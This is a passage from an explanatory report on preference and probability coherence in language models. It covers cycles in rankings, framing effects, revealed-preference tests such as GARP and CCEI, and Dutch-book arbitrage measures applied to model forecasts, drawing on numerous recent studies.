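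The method even favours the mixture for such a model. Song and colleagues note that only 5% of possible patterns of rates for five options meet the mixture condition, compared with 12% for the weak condition. When data fit two explanations equally well, the Bayes factor is higher for the one that rules out more patterns. If every pattern is equally likely beforehand, a perfect fit gives a Bayes factor of about 20 for the mixture condition and about 8 for the weak one. A higher Bayes factor for the mixture therefore needn't mean that the model draws from several rankings.

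This may also explain why the base models had no violations. The researchers suggest that the extra training made the chat and instruct versions more variable. It seems at least as likely that the training made their choices firmer, since only a model with some firm choices can violate the mixture condition.

### How both results can be right

The two studies tested different conditions. A model with rates of 90%, 90% and 80% breaks the strong condition that Chawla and colleagues tested but meets both conditions that Song and colleagues tested.

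Their methods also differ in sensitivity. With 20 answers on a pair, a measured rate of 60% has a typical error of about 11 percentage points, so a shortfall of three points would be too small to detect without averaging over many triples, such as the 19,600 used here. The gambles differ in only two numbers, whereas jokes and people in the path of a car differ in many ways. The model would need just one rule to rank all the gambles, as with the portfolios in the earlier experiment.

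*Do large language models rank moral values?*, a follow-up by the Llama researchers and others, tests the mixture idea more directly and finds little support for it. The researchers gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three other models sets of seven short scenes, each showing a violation of a different moral principle, such as loyalty or fairness, and asked which of two scenes was worse. They read each model's probabilities for the two answers directly, which gives the rates that repeated sampling would approach as the number of samples grew. Each model judged 12 sets (six levels of severity, in two orders), for a total of 60 sets of judgments.

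| Condition | Sets that met it, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| One ranking, followed at least half the time on every pair | 36 |
| A mixture of rankings | 13 |
| One ranking, followed at least 90% of the time on every pair | 8 |

More sets fit one ranking than fit a mixture of rankings. For example, if the model always picks A over B and B over C but splits evenly between A and C, its choices fit one ranking but not a mixture. Adding components to the fit that Chawla and colleagues used wouldn't let it match such sets, because Bradley-Terry choices and coin flips both satisfy the mixture condition, and so does any mix of them.

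The test is strict, however. A set of seven scenes has 35 triples, and a tiny violation in any one of them fails the whole set, so the figure of 13 probably understates how closely a mixture of rankings fits the answers. The models also answered without reasoning first, and the researchers leave open whether reasoning would make the choices more orderly.

Pooling can hide these failures. When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models met the mixture condition, including Gemini, which had met it in none of its sets. Averaging rates that meet the condition always gives rates that meet it, but averaging rates that fail it can also give rates that meet it. The Llama study combined both orders, and Chawla and colleagues fitted their components to data combined from eight conditions, so both may make a mixture look more plausible than it is.

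### Separate calls and one conversation

If a model does draw rankings at random, how much money a trader could take from it depends on how long it keeps each ranking. Suppose the model with three rankings holds A, a trader always offers it, for $1, the option that beats its current one in most draws, and the fee doesn't change its choices.

If the trader makes each offer in a separate call, the model draws a new ranking each time and accepts two offers in three, whatever it holds. After 100 offers, the model has paid about $67 and gone round the circle about 22 times. If the trader makes all the offers in one conversation and the model keeps the ranking it drew at the start, the model stops trading once it has its favourite.

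| Ranking kept throughout | What it accepts | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Nothing | $0 |
| C, A, B | C | $1 |
| B, C, A | C, then B | $2 |

This contrast is an inference from a simple model of choice and needs to be tested. Song and colleagues asked each question without memory of the others and left the study of choices across a history to future work. Chawla and colleagues also asked about each pair separately.

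Research on other kinds of question shows that earlier answers do affect later ones, though this would not always prevent cycles. *CAPE* (2025) had models answer a 120-item personality questionnaire, and they chose option (c) only two or three times. When the researchers falsified the conversation so that (c) appeared as the answer to every earlier item, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B switched to (c) completely, while other models shifted less. A model that copies the letter of its last answer isn't keeping to any ranking, and could still trade in a circle.

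*Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) found that a Llama 3.1 model answered some questions differently in different conversations, and did so more often when each conversation kept to one topic. This fits the idea that the model's answers can settle into one pattern in one conversation and a different pattern in the next, though the model wasn't choosing between options that had value to it.

Even a model that keeps one ranking for a whole conversation would lose money to a trader who can start new conversations. The model always ends a conversation with its favourite option, but the ranking drawn for the next conversation may put that option last. Whichever option it holds, it is equally likely to pay $0, $1 or $2 in the next conversation, so it loses $1 per conversation on average.

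## Wording, option order and answer format

A framing effect is a change in choice caused by wording, option order or answer format while the options stay the same. For example, a model might pick a kayak over $500 when the prompt lists the kayak first, but the $500 when it lists the money first. A preference cycle, by contrast, needs at least three options and can appear under a single prompt. A model can therefore show strong framing effects and still rank the options consistently under each wording, or give the same circular answers under every wording.

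Framing effects are large in some models, and a trader who writes the prompts could use them.

### Option order and labels

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They listed the four possible answers in ascending or descending order and asked for either the number of an answer or its text. All five models changed some of their answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift was often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. This comparison exaggerates the problem a little, because a country's figure averages over many people, while a model that changes its answer has to move by at least a third of the scale.

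Training can make a model's apparent opinion depend on where an answer appears in the list. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), researchers trained models on different mixtures of opinion texts and measured how the mixture affected the models' answers. They then reversed the order of the answer options but kept the numbers beside them in ascending order. In most cases the measured trend reversed too, as it would if the models had partly learned to pick a number or position.

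Order effects are small in some newer tests. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of models' tendency to agree with users, reran 60 items per model with the options in the opposite order. Five of 60 comparisons showed a detectable difference, and no difference exceeded 8.5 percentage points.

Option order can also change how much a model will pay. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) inferred prices from models' choices between alternatives with different features. Swapping the order of the alternatives changed the prices, though they stayed roughly the same size. Order bias was weaker in the three models analysed this way than in smaller ones, whose choices the researchers couldn't fit with the same formula.

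### Gains and losses

A sure option that saves 200 of 600 people is the same as one that lets 400 die, but people tend to take it under the first description and gamble under the second. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested for this effect with 11,519 choices. Each scenario put 600 units at risk, such as people in an outbreak or hectares of forest. The sure option saved a third of them, and the gamble saved all or none. They worded each scenario both as gains and as losses, and ran every prompt 30 times at a temperature of 1.0.

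In some runs, the models could also read up to four cards with details such as cost and timing. The table shows how often each model took the sure option.

| Model | Gain wording, no cards | Loss wording, no cards | Gain wording, up to 4 cards | Loss wording, up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 100% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 100% | 94% |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 100% | 90% |
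| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 98% | 92% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 99% | 68% |
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 23% | 100% | 34% |

Without cards, all six models shifted towards the gamble under loss wording, and the majority choice reversed in four of them. With four cards, only GPT-4o mini's majority choice still reversed. Most of the card details counted against the gamble, and the prompts with cards had an extra step in which the model chose what to read, so this result doesn't show that information removes framing effects.

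All six models answered without reasoning first. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a 2026 comparison of 20 models by Ge and colleagues, which found that wording choices as gains or losses affected conversational models but not reasoning models.

In a preprint, Puutio and Do audited GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, a model they call GPT-Mini, and DeepSeek with 1,600 completions. Gain and loss wording produced inconsistent choices 33% of the time. The audit also used Allais-type gambles, which test whether changing two gambles in the same way reverses the choice between them, and found violations 36% of the time. Another test checked whether a choice between an earlier and a later payment stays the same when both move further into the future, and found violations 34% of the time. These last two tests change the options themselves, so a violation is neither a framing effect nor a cycle.

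Puutio and Do attribute such errors to next-token prediction. This explanation is hard to reconcile with Ge and colleagues' result, because reasoning models also produce their answers by predicting tokens.

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) reports a much larger effect. Researchers gave 82 models two logically equivalent versions of a voting problem, with 20 trials per version. Each model had to weigh its own interest against the group's. The models chose Option B in 4.3% of answers to one version and 68.8% of answers to the other. However, the result of a vote depends on what the other voters do, so a model can reasonably change its vote if the wording changes what it expects of them.

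### Paraphrases

Paraphrasing a question usually has less effect than switching it between gains and losses, but not always. Chandramouli and Gernand wrote two paraphrases of each original scenario. Without cards, the gap between gain and loss wording varied across the three versions by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. With 60 runs per wording, a difference of 7 points could easily be noise, but 50 could not. Testing only one prompt can therefore give a badly wrong estimate of the size of a framing effect.

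*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) contains the best evidence of stability. It tested five versions of each of four tasks and measured how much the models' value scores varied between versions, as a share of the average score. The variation was 9.3% for a standard values questionnaire, but only 1.7% to 2.5% for tasks in which the models made decisions guided by values. The scores are averages over many scenarios, though, so individual choices could have flipped in opposite directions and cancelled out.

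*Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) tested more trivial preferences, and its 50 prompts gave a fuller picture of how preferences vary from prompt to prompt. Models compared items such as numbers, names and cities, and the researchers checked which features made an item likely to be chosen. They concluded that the choice of prompt activates or suppresses each preference. Preferences among numbers mostly varied more than those among names and cities.

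Loaded wording can also outweigh position. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) reports that, in Google's Gemma 4, the effect of how a source was described was 1.05 and the effect of its position was 0.27, a ratio of about four to one. The position figure is a half-effect, so if the wording figure is a full effect, the ratio is about two to one.

### Adding a neutral answer

Forced choices hide indifference, but a neutral option lets the model express it. Khan and colleagues added one to the comparisons of human lives that Mazeika and colleagues had used to estimate exchange rates. They asked GPT-4o about every pair of 11 countries, in both directions, three times each. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, the model favoured some countries over others, as in the original study. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it picked the midpoint every time.

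They infer that models largely construct their answers in response to the format of the question. The result undermines the claim that GPT-4o would trade lives at a particular rate, but it doesn't show that the forced answers were meaningless. If GPT-4o had only been picking a favourite position on the scale, averaging over both directions would have produced a tie, and it didn't. "No preference" may also be what a chat model learns to say about the value of lives, whatever it would do if it had to decide whom to help.

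In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to choose between pairs drawn from 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and allowed the neutral answers "Equal Preference" and "Depends". Between 48.2% and 100% of the answers were neutral, depending on the model.

The researchers ranked each model's values using only its decisive answers, then compared this ranking with one based on the model's forced choices in 3,000 dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.7, compared with about 0.2 when the first ranking also used forced answers. This suggests that forced answers about close pairs obscure preferences that predict other choices. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to zero or below for many models, because few decisive choices were left for ranking the values.

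### Free text and forced answers

The form of the reply can change the direction of an order effect. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, GPT-5 mini favoured the first option by 15.8 points when it restated its view in open text. It favoured the last option by 12.9 points in a forced choice and by 23.3 points when it answered yes or no. Correcting this model's free-text results for the order bias measured in a forced choice would therefore make them worse.

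Khan and colleagues had models compare 600 pairs of cover letters, rewritten to express opposite cultural values such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for a rationale before the rating significantly changed the results on three of six cultural dimensions. Asking the models to rate each letter separately instead of comparing the two also significantly changed the results on three dimensions, though not exactly the same three.

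### Roles and tasks

Khan and colleagues also told the models to judge the letters as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. They argue that these roles shouldn't disagree about the quality of a letter, but the role significantly changed the ratings on three of the six dimensions.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task instead of the role. Five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, made more than 1.2 million pairwise choices, either in answer to a bare question or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

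In one experiment, models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which has the more interesting culture. The researchers asked each question 20 times per task and compared every pair of tasks for each model and trait. The task significantly changed the choices in 37% of the 300 comparisons, while chance would produce about 5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive, with 33 of its 60 comparisons significant, and Llama 3.1 8B the least, with 15. These figures exclude the choices that changed when the options swapped places, about a fifth of all trials.

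A second experiment fitted utilities to 50 outcomes. The categories kept roughly the same order across tasks, but the rates at which models traded one outcome for another typically changed by a factor of about 2.5.

A model writing a video script speaks for the user who will read it aloud, so its choices may reflect what would suit that user. In that case, the task hasn't changed the model's own preferences, if it has any. But this doesn't help researchers predict what the model will do, because deployed models are usually working on tasks for someone.

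### How pooling creates and hides cycles

Researchers often combine answers from several prompts, which can produce a cycle that no single prompt produces. Suppose a model ranks three options as A, B, C under one wording and as C, A, B under another, and always follows the ranking for the wording it is given. If it compares B with C under the first wording and A with C under the second, it picks B over C and C over A. It picks A over B under both wordings, so the combined answers form a cycle.

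| | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wording | A | B | A |
| Second wording | A | C | C |

Neither row contains a cycle. But if the researcher asks about each pair once and picks the wording at random, the model will produce a cycle whenever the question "B or C?" uses the first wording and "C or A?" uses the second. This happens 25% of the time, the same rate as if the model answered by coin flip. Asking about every pair in both wordings removes the cycle but leaves two ties. If three wordings produced the three rankings of the Condorcet paradox, the majority answers would form a stable cycle even after the researcher asked about every pair in every wording and pooled the results.

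Pooling can also hide a real cycle. In this example, the model has circular preferences under the first wording and a firm ranking under the second.

| | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wording | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Second wording | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Average | 80% | 80% | 40% |

The averages fit the ranking A, B, C, but a trader who used only the first wording would face a model whose preferences form a cycle. Counting cycles within each wording avoids both errors, and researchers can then report separately how often choices reverse between wordings.

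### When the trader chooses the words

A trader who controls the wording can exploit a model with two options instead of a cycle of three. Suppose a model holds the sure option in one of Chandramouli and Gernand's scenarios. The trader describes both options in terms of losses, and the model pays $1 to swap for the gamble. Before the gamble is settled, the trader describes the same options in terms of gains, and the model pays $1 to swap back. The model now holds the option it started with and has $2 less.

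No model in the study traded anything, but we can estimate how often this would work from the rates without cards, assuming that the model would make the same choices when it had to pay and that all the scenarios are alike. Llama 4 Maverick takes the gamble 95% of the time under loss wording and the sure option 84% of the time under gain wording, so it would complete both trades about 80% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash would do so about 29% of the time, even though it usually prefers the sure option under both wordings.

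The model is exploitable in this report's sense only if it has enough information to work out that the two descriptions match. Read literally, "200 people are saved" leaves open what happens to the other 400, whereas the loss version specifies that 400 will die. If the model reasonably reads the first description that way, the trader profits from knowing something the model doesn't, like a seller who hides a fault in a car.

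The model must also be free to refuse, as it would be with a real offer. A forced choice doesn't allow this, even though a model that would answer "No preference" might keep what it has.

A money pump requires more than getting a model to overpay. A hotel might get a higher price for a room with a view by listing that room first, but the guest still gets the room. For a money pump, the hotel must also be able to buy the room back for less by describing it differently.

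A developer could block the two-trade pump by having the agent swap only if it prefers the new option under both wordings. The agent would then never pay to swap and then pay again to swap back. The trader could still look for a third wording, so the protection is much stronger if the developer's software rewrites every offer in a standard form.

### The dispute over averaging

The case for averaging is strongest for option order. *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) models choice by giving each option an underlying utility, plus a boost when the frame favours it. If all the underlying utilities are equal, any pattern in the choices comes from the frame.

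Suppose a model's score for a kayak is one point higher than its score for $500, and whichever option comes first gets three extra points. Using the conversion from scores to probabilities described earlier, the model picks the kayak 98% of the time when it comes first and 12% of the time when it comes second. The average, 55%, correctly shows that the model prefers the kayak but understates the strength of the preference, because without the order bias the model would pick the kayak 73% of the time. If the boost is the same in both orders, the average always gets the direction right, because each option benefits from the boost once.

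Researchers cannot average over every possible wording, so their results depend on which ones they include. For example, when Chandramouli and Gernand gave each topic equal weight in both gain and loss wording, GPT-4o's framing gap never met their standard for being negligible. The gap met that standard with three cards and with four after they added the paraphrases, which existed only for the original scenarios.

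Critics go further and argue that an average may not describe anything. Trhlik and colleagues regard a model's preferences as a family of stances that depend on context. They found that the bare question isn't a neutral midpoint, since all five models leaned more towards richer countries when asked it than they did on average across the tasks. On this view, a single utility function describes the model in a situation where nobody uses it.

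Some results held up despite this instability. Trhlik and colleagues found that the broad ordering of outcomes survived changes of task, and Mahajan and colleagues found that models' decisive answers predicted choices in a different setting. Both results fit a model that has some firm preferences and many weak ones, and whose answers in close cases depend on the wording. Claims about close cases, such as how a model ranks countries or how many lives it would trade for others, are therefore the least secure. Researchers should show that such claims hold under each wording before averaging across wordings.

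A model's average choice rate across wordings matters much less to a trader than its rates under the most extreme wordings. Suppose one model always picks the kayak under one wording and always picks the $500 under another, while a second model picks at random under both. Both pick the kayak 50% of the time on average, but a trader who alternates the wordings can sell the first model a swap every time, while the second will refuse about half the offers.

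## Losses computed from a model's answers

Researchers can calculate how much money a trader could gain from a model's inconsistent answers without offering the model any trades. They can do this when the model divides a budget between goods whose prices change, or when it states the probability of an event. A simple choice, such as picking a kayak over $500, isn't enough because it doesn't show how much the model would pay to switch.

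### Buying the dearer fruit

Suppose a model has $10 to spend on fruit on Monday and another $10 on Tuesday, and each day it buys more of whichever fruit costs more.

| | Pear basket (2 apples, 4 pears) | Apple basket (4 apples, 2 pears) |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: apples $1, pears $2 | $10, bought | $8 |
| Tuesday: apples $2, pears $1 | $8 | $10, bought |

On Monday the model bought the pear basket when it could have had the apple basket and $2 in change. On Tuesday it bought the apple basket when it could have had the pear basket and $2 in change. If the model prefers more fruit to less, no utility function fits both purchases.

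The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out pairs of purchases like this. Buying a basket reveals that the agent likes it at least as much as any other basket it could have afforded that day. If purchases reveal A over B and B over C, they also reveal A over C. An agent obeys GARP if it never buys a basket on a day when another that it has revealed to be at least as good costs less. Andrews (2026) explains in *Revealed Rationality* that the economist Sydney Afriat proved that purchases obey GARP exactly when some utility function that rises with the quantity of each good explains all of them. This is the budget version of the earlier result about cycles in pairwise choices.

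The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) measures how badly a set of purchases breaks GARP by how far the budgets must shrink before the contradiction disappears. If we count a basket as affordable only when it cost less than 80% of what the model spent, neither purchase reveals a preference between the baskets, because the other basket cost $8, which is exactly 80% of the $10 spent. At any higher percentage the contradiction remains, so the CCEI is 0.8. A consistent shopper scores 1.

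The money pump index is the amount overspent divided by total spending. The model overspent by $2 on each of the two days, so the index is $4 out of $20, or 0.2.

The shortfall in the CCEI is also 0.2, but only because the two mistakes are equally large. The CCEI depends on just the smallest mistake in the cycle. Suppose Tuesday's prices had been about $1.68 for apples and $1.63 for pears, so that the apple basket still cost $10 but the pear basket cost $9.90. Shrinking the budgets by 1% would remove Tuesday's half of the contradiction, so the CCEI would be 0.99, while the money pump index would be $2.10 out of $20, or about 0.1.

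Andrews points out that the CCEI can equal 1 even when GARP fails, as it would if the pear basket cost exactly $10 on Tuesday. Drawing the prices at random makes such ties practically impossible. Money pump indices don't have this problem, but they can jump when a purchase changes only slightly, which makes them awkward to use in training.

### Who gets the four dollars

*Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2026) describes how a trader could collect the money. In the fruit example, the trader starts with a pear basket. On Monday the trader sells it to the model for $10 and buys an apple basket for $8. On Tuesday the trader sells the apple basket to the model for $10 and buys a pear basket for $8. The trader again has a pear basket, plus $4.

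The model pays $20 in total, the same as it would have paid in a shop. The trader's $4 is what the model would have saved by buying the same two baskets in the opposite order. An ordinary money pump leaves the agent with the goods it started with and less money, but the fruit buyer ends up with two baskets it wanted and has overpaid for them, whether or not a trader is involved. Saying it overpaid assumes that it doesn't mind which basket it gets on which day. A shopper who needed pears for a party on Monday may have made no mistake.

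A large set of purchases can contain many contradictory cycles. One index averages over the cycles and another takes the worst. Lanier and colleagues instead calculate the most a trader could make from the whole set of purchases. This total can be positive even for a shopper who obeys GARP. Suppose someone buys one apple on Monday for $1 and, because Tuesday is payday, two apples on Tuesday for $2 each. Buying two on Monday and one on Tuesday would have cost $4 instead of $5, so the total is $1, but these preferences contain no cycle. A positive total is therefore weaker evidence of irrationality than a GARP violation.

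A trader also has to know what the model will buy. Lanier and colleagues prove that, in the long run, a trader who knows only how often each price and each basket comes up earns as much on average as one who foresees every purchase. With a language model, the trader may not need to wait for the long run, because anyone with access to the same model can ask it the same questions in advance.

### Language models with a budget

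In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), Chen, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide in four kinds of task, about risk, time, sharing with others, and food. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reuses the risk and sharing tasks and describes their format. In each of 25 rounds, the agent divides 100 points between two accounts, or between itself and another person. The rate at which points turn into payoffs changes from round to round.

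GPT-3.5's average CCEI was above 0.997 in every kind of task, higher than that of people in comparable experiments. On average, shrinking its budgets by less than half a percent removed every contradiction in its choices. Luck doesn't explain this consistency, since simulated agents that divided their budgets at random broke GARP 99.9% of the time.

A high GARP score is limited evidence of sensible choice, because many crude rules get a perfect score. A model that put all 100 points into the first account in every round would never break GARP, and neither would one that always split the points evenly. Chen and colleagues also ran a check based on a method by Andreoni and Miller, which usually builds artificial subjects by mixing the choices of real ones. In this check, GPT-3.5's choices led to GARP violations 7.9% to 26.3% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 95.4% to 99.8% for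 people's choices. The low figures suggest that GPT-3.5 made nearly the same choices in every run, as it would if it were following a simple rule.

Tests with two goods are also easy, because any violation of GARP already shows up between two purchases. A cycle like Mr. S.'s, in which no two choices contradict each other directly, can't occur. Andrews notes that the tests also used few budgets, and suggests that richer tests, which are much cheaper to run on models than on people, would be more demanding.

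Some evidence suggests that GPT-3.5's good score depends on the setting. According to Andrews, Wen (2025) found that giving a model a professional role, such as "biotechnology expert" or "economist", made it comply with GARP substantially less. Seror (2024), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, adapted the test to moral questions by having models answer the same survey repeatedly with different sets of permitted answers, and the results varied between models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes from this literature that models look rational in some narrow domains and fragile in others, and that results change with the prompt and the model version. A CCEI of 0.997 for a 2023 model is therefore weak evidence of how a current model would spend money on a user's behalf.

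### Tickets on the weather

A model's stated probabilities allow a more direct calculation of losses. Suppose a model puts the chance of rain at 0.6 and the chance of no rain at 0.5. At those probabilities, it should be willing to pay $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and $0.50 for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. A trader who sells it both tickets collects $1.10 and pays out $1 whether or not it rains. De Finetti proved that a set of probabilities allows a guaranteed loss like this, called a Dutch book, exactly when no probability distribution is consistent with the set.

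In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) use this theorem to measure a model's incoherence. They treat its probabilities as prices at which it would buy or sell, and choose the trader's bets with a linear program, a standard method for finding the best value under linear constraints. The bets can be for or against each event, and the program maximizes the trader's worst-case profit on tickets with a total face value of at most $1. If the probabilities are coherent, this maximum is zero.

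The rain trade earns $0.10 on two $1 tickets, or $0.05 per dollar of tickets. Andrews and Sarkar show that this figure is also the smallest change that would make the probabilities coherent, measured by the largest adjustment to any one probability. Moving rain to 0.55 and no rain to 0.45 changes each by 0.05. In Goldstein's betting example, the trader makes $40 on three $100 tickets, or about $0.13 per dollar.

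### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar's data cover two stocks on each of 50 trading days between August and December 2025. For each stock, a model saw the last 60 daily returns, without the company's name, and estimated the chance that the next day's return would fall in a given set of ranges. There were four ranges, divided at zero and at one standard deviation above and below it. The 14 events were every combination of ranges except none and all four. The researchers asked about each event in a separate session, as if the questions came from different users.

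In one particularly incoherent case, the model assigned probabilities of 0.4000 to a fall of up to one standard deviation, 0.3833 to a rise of up to one, and 0.8167 to a return in either range. The first two probabilities add up to only 0.7833. The trader buys a third of a ticket on each range, sells a third of a ticket on the combination, and makes about $0.011 whatever happens.

Most of the tests used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, partly because earlier exploration had suggested it was unusually coherent. The table compares its average result with the least coherent of the 15 models and with three invented forecasters.

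| Forecaster | Sure profit per $1 of tickets |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, stock returns | $0.002 |
| Rain 0.6, no rain 0.5 | $0.05 |
| Goldstein's three bets | $0.13 |
| Mistral Small 3.2, stock returns | $0.20 |
| Always answers 50%, stock returns | $0.25 |

The last row is a baseline for judging Mistral's figure. A forecaster that answered 50% to all 14 questions would pay $2 for tickets on the four separate ranges, exactly one of which pays $1, so it would lose $1 on the four tickets. Mistral Small 3.2 lost nearly that much, while GPT-OSS-120B lost about a hundredth as much. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, the trader's profit was at least $0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days, far more than rounding could explain.

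The other 13 models lay in between. They included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both much newer than GPT-OSS-120B, so newer models weren't always more coherent on this test. Models with more coherent forecasts tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91), but accuracy varied far less between models than coherence did.

A model's answers can be perfectly coherent and still badly wrong. If a model assigned probability 1 to every stock rising by 150% tomorrow, a trader could not make a guaranteed profit by betting against it, but the model would lose almost any individual bet.

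### What changes the size of the profit

Sampling noise explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence. When the researchers asked each question five times, 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs, and averaging the runs reduced the incoherence only slightly. Repeated sampling removes many cycles in pairwise choices, but the errors here were stable enough that a trader could rely on them.

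GPT-OSS-120B became almost perfectly coherent when it saw all 14 questions in a single prompt. Asking about an event together with its opposite also helped. The model can evidently make its answers agree when it sees the questions together, but it doesn't when it gets each question separately.

Adding text to the prompt often increased the profit that could be made from the model's answers. Naming the company increased it slightly. A news headline increased it a lot, as did instructions to start from how often past returns had fallen in each range, but supplying those frequencies directly reduced it. Most irrelevant notes, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", also increased the profit. The largest increases, about tenfold, came from a remark that the user's gut feeling was around 70% and from an expression of optimism.

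The profit also depends on how many related questions the researchers ask. Adding 16 questions about two stocks at once, such as whether both would fall sharply, raised it by about $0.0024 per dollar of tickets, more than the entire profit from GPT-OSS-120B's answers in the basic test. Extra questions cannot lower the profit, because the trader can ignore them. But the profit also rose when the researchers kept the number of questions fixed and chose ones with tighter logical links.

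### Three rules and how models break them

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested language models on three rules of probability separately, using questions about politics, markets and technology. Normalization requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 100%. Monotonicity requires a broader event to be at least as likely as a narrower one it contains. Extensionality requires an event to have the same probability when it is described in different words. The examples below come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the last column assumes $1 tickets.

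| Rule broken | Questions | Answers | Sure profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization | China will blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 / it won't | 35% / 88% | $0.23 |
| Monotonicity | Russia will control at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026 / at least 75% | 60% / 80% | $0.20 |
| Extensionality | At least 1,000 deaths in direct India–Pakistan conflict before 2027 / a death toll in four figures | 3% / 10% | $0.07 |

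A trader can exploit the Donbass answers by buying the 70% ticket from the model for $0.60 and selling it the 75% ticket for $0.80, a gain of $0.20. If Russia controls at least 75%, both tickets pay and the payouts cancel out. If Russia controls between 70% and 75%, the trader collects another dollar.

Filbry and colleagues tested three models on ten scenarios for each rule. When they asked each question in a separate chat, the models broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they kept the questions in one chat, Gemini broke a rule in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one of 30. These results agree with the stock experiment and with Goldstein's concession that a model might be consistent within a conversation. A trader trying to exploit a model therefore has a reason to ask each question in a new chat.

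The high rates for separate chats probably overstate the problem. The researchers counted any violation, however small, and the models answered each question only once, with some randomness. Answers of 30% and 31% to the same question would therefore count as a violation. A monotonicity scenario had six thresholds, and any two could be out of order. Some of the supposedly equivalent questions also differ in meaning. Qwen 2.5 32B gave a 70% chance that courts would "block" some restrictions on mail-in ballots and a 60% chance that they would "strike down" the restrictions. These answers may be reasonable, since a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down.

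### Why the probabilities don't add up

Zhu and Griffiths (2024) offer an explanation for some of these errors in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events and combined the answers into sums that should equal zero. The sums differed from zero in a regular pattern similar to the one found in people. One explanation they favour is that each answer mixes the model's evidence with a prior belief that pulls it towards the middle.

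Suppose A has a 30% chance and "B but not A" has a 20% chance, so "A or B" has a 50% chance. A forecaster that moves every number a fifth of the way towards 50% reports 34%, 26% and 50%. A trader can sell it tickets that pay $100 on each of the first two events for a total of $60 and buy a matching ticket on "A or B" for $50, for a sure profit of $10. No answer is more than six points off, but the errors add up because the forecaster overstates the first two probabilities and gets the third right.

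Zhu and Griffiths found smaller deviations in the larger models of each family, though none was fully coherent. In the preprint *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) argues that one source of incoherence would remain at any scale. For example, training text might come from two equally common authors, one who always asserts a claim and one who always denies it. The first writes formally 75% of the time and the second 25%. A perfect predictor of this text should give the claim a 75% chance when it continues a formal passage and 25% when it continues a casual one. A trader who asks about the claim in both styles can then buy a ticket on it for $0.25 and sell it for $0.75, a sure profit of $0.50.

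Style is evidence about a text's author, so the predictor is right to use it on its training text, but it is wrong to treat a user's style as evidence about the claim. Dragonevskiy's proof has the same gap as Goldstein's argument, because it covers only models trained solely to predict text, and further training could teach a model to ignore the style of the question. In his tests on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, probabilities were nearly coherent within one question format, but differences between formats and errors with negation allowed profits of up to $0.15 per dollar of tickets.

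### Improving a forecast before the outcome

Incoherence increases a forecast's squared error even if no one bets on it. Suppose we correct the rain forecast from 0.6 for rain and 0.5 for no rain to 0.55 and 0.45. The sum of the squared errors falls by 0.005 whether or not it rains.

| | Rain 0.6, no rain 0.5 | Rain 0.55, no rain 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| It rains | 0.410 | 0.405 |
| It stays dry | 0.610 | 0.605 |

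The corrected forecast is better by 0.005 in either case, so we know it is an improvement before we see the weather. Paleka and colleagues (2025) used this idea to build an arbitrage measure for forecasts. According to Andrews, they ask a model logically related questions, such as an event and its negation or two events and their conjunction, and calculate how much an adversary could improve the forecasts whatever happens. They found substantial inconsistencies even in models that used extended reasoning, and models with more consistent forecasts were more accurate.

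The guaranteed gain can be small. In the example, correcting a forecast that was off by five points in each answer improved its score by only about 1%. Coherence and accuracy may go together mainly because the same abilities produce both. Andrews cites another result that fits this reading. Training models on the outcomes of past forecasts reduced their violations on Paleka and colleagues' measure, although the training didn't target consistency.

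### Coherence as a training target

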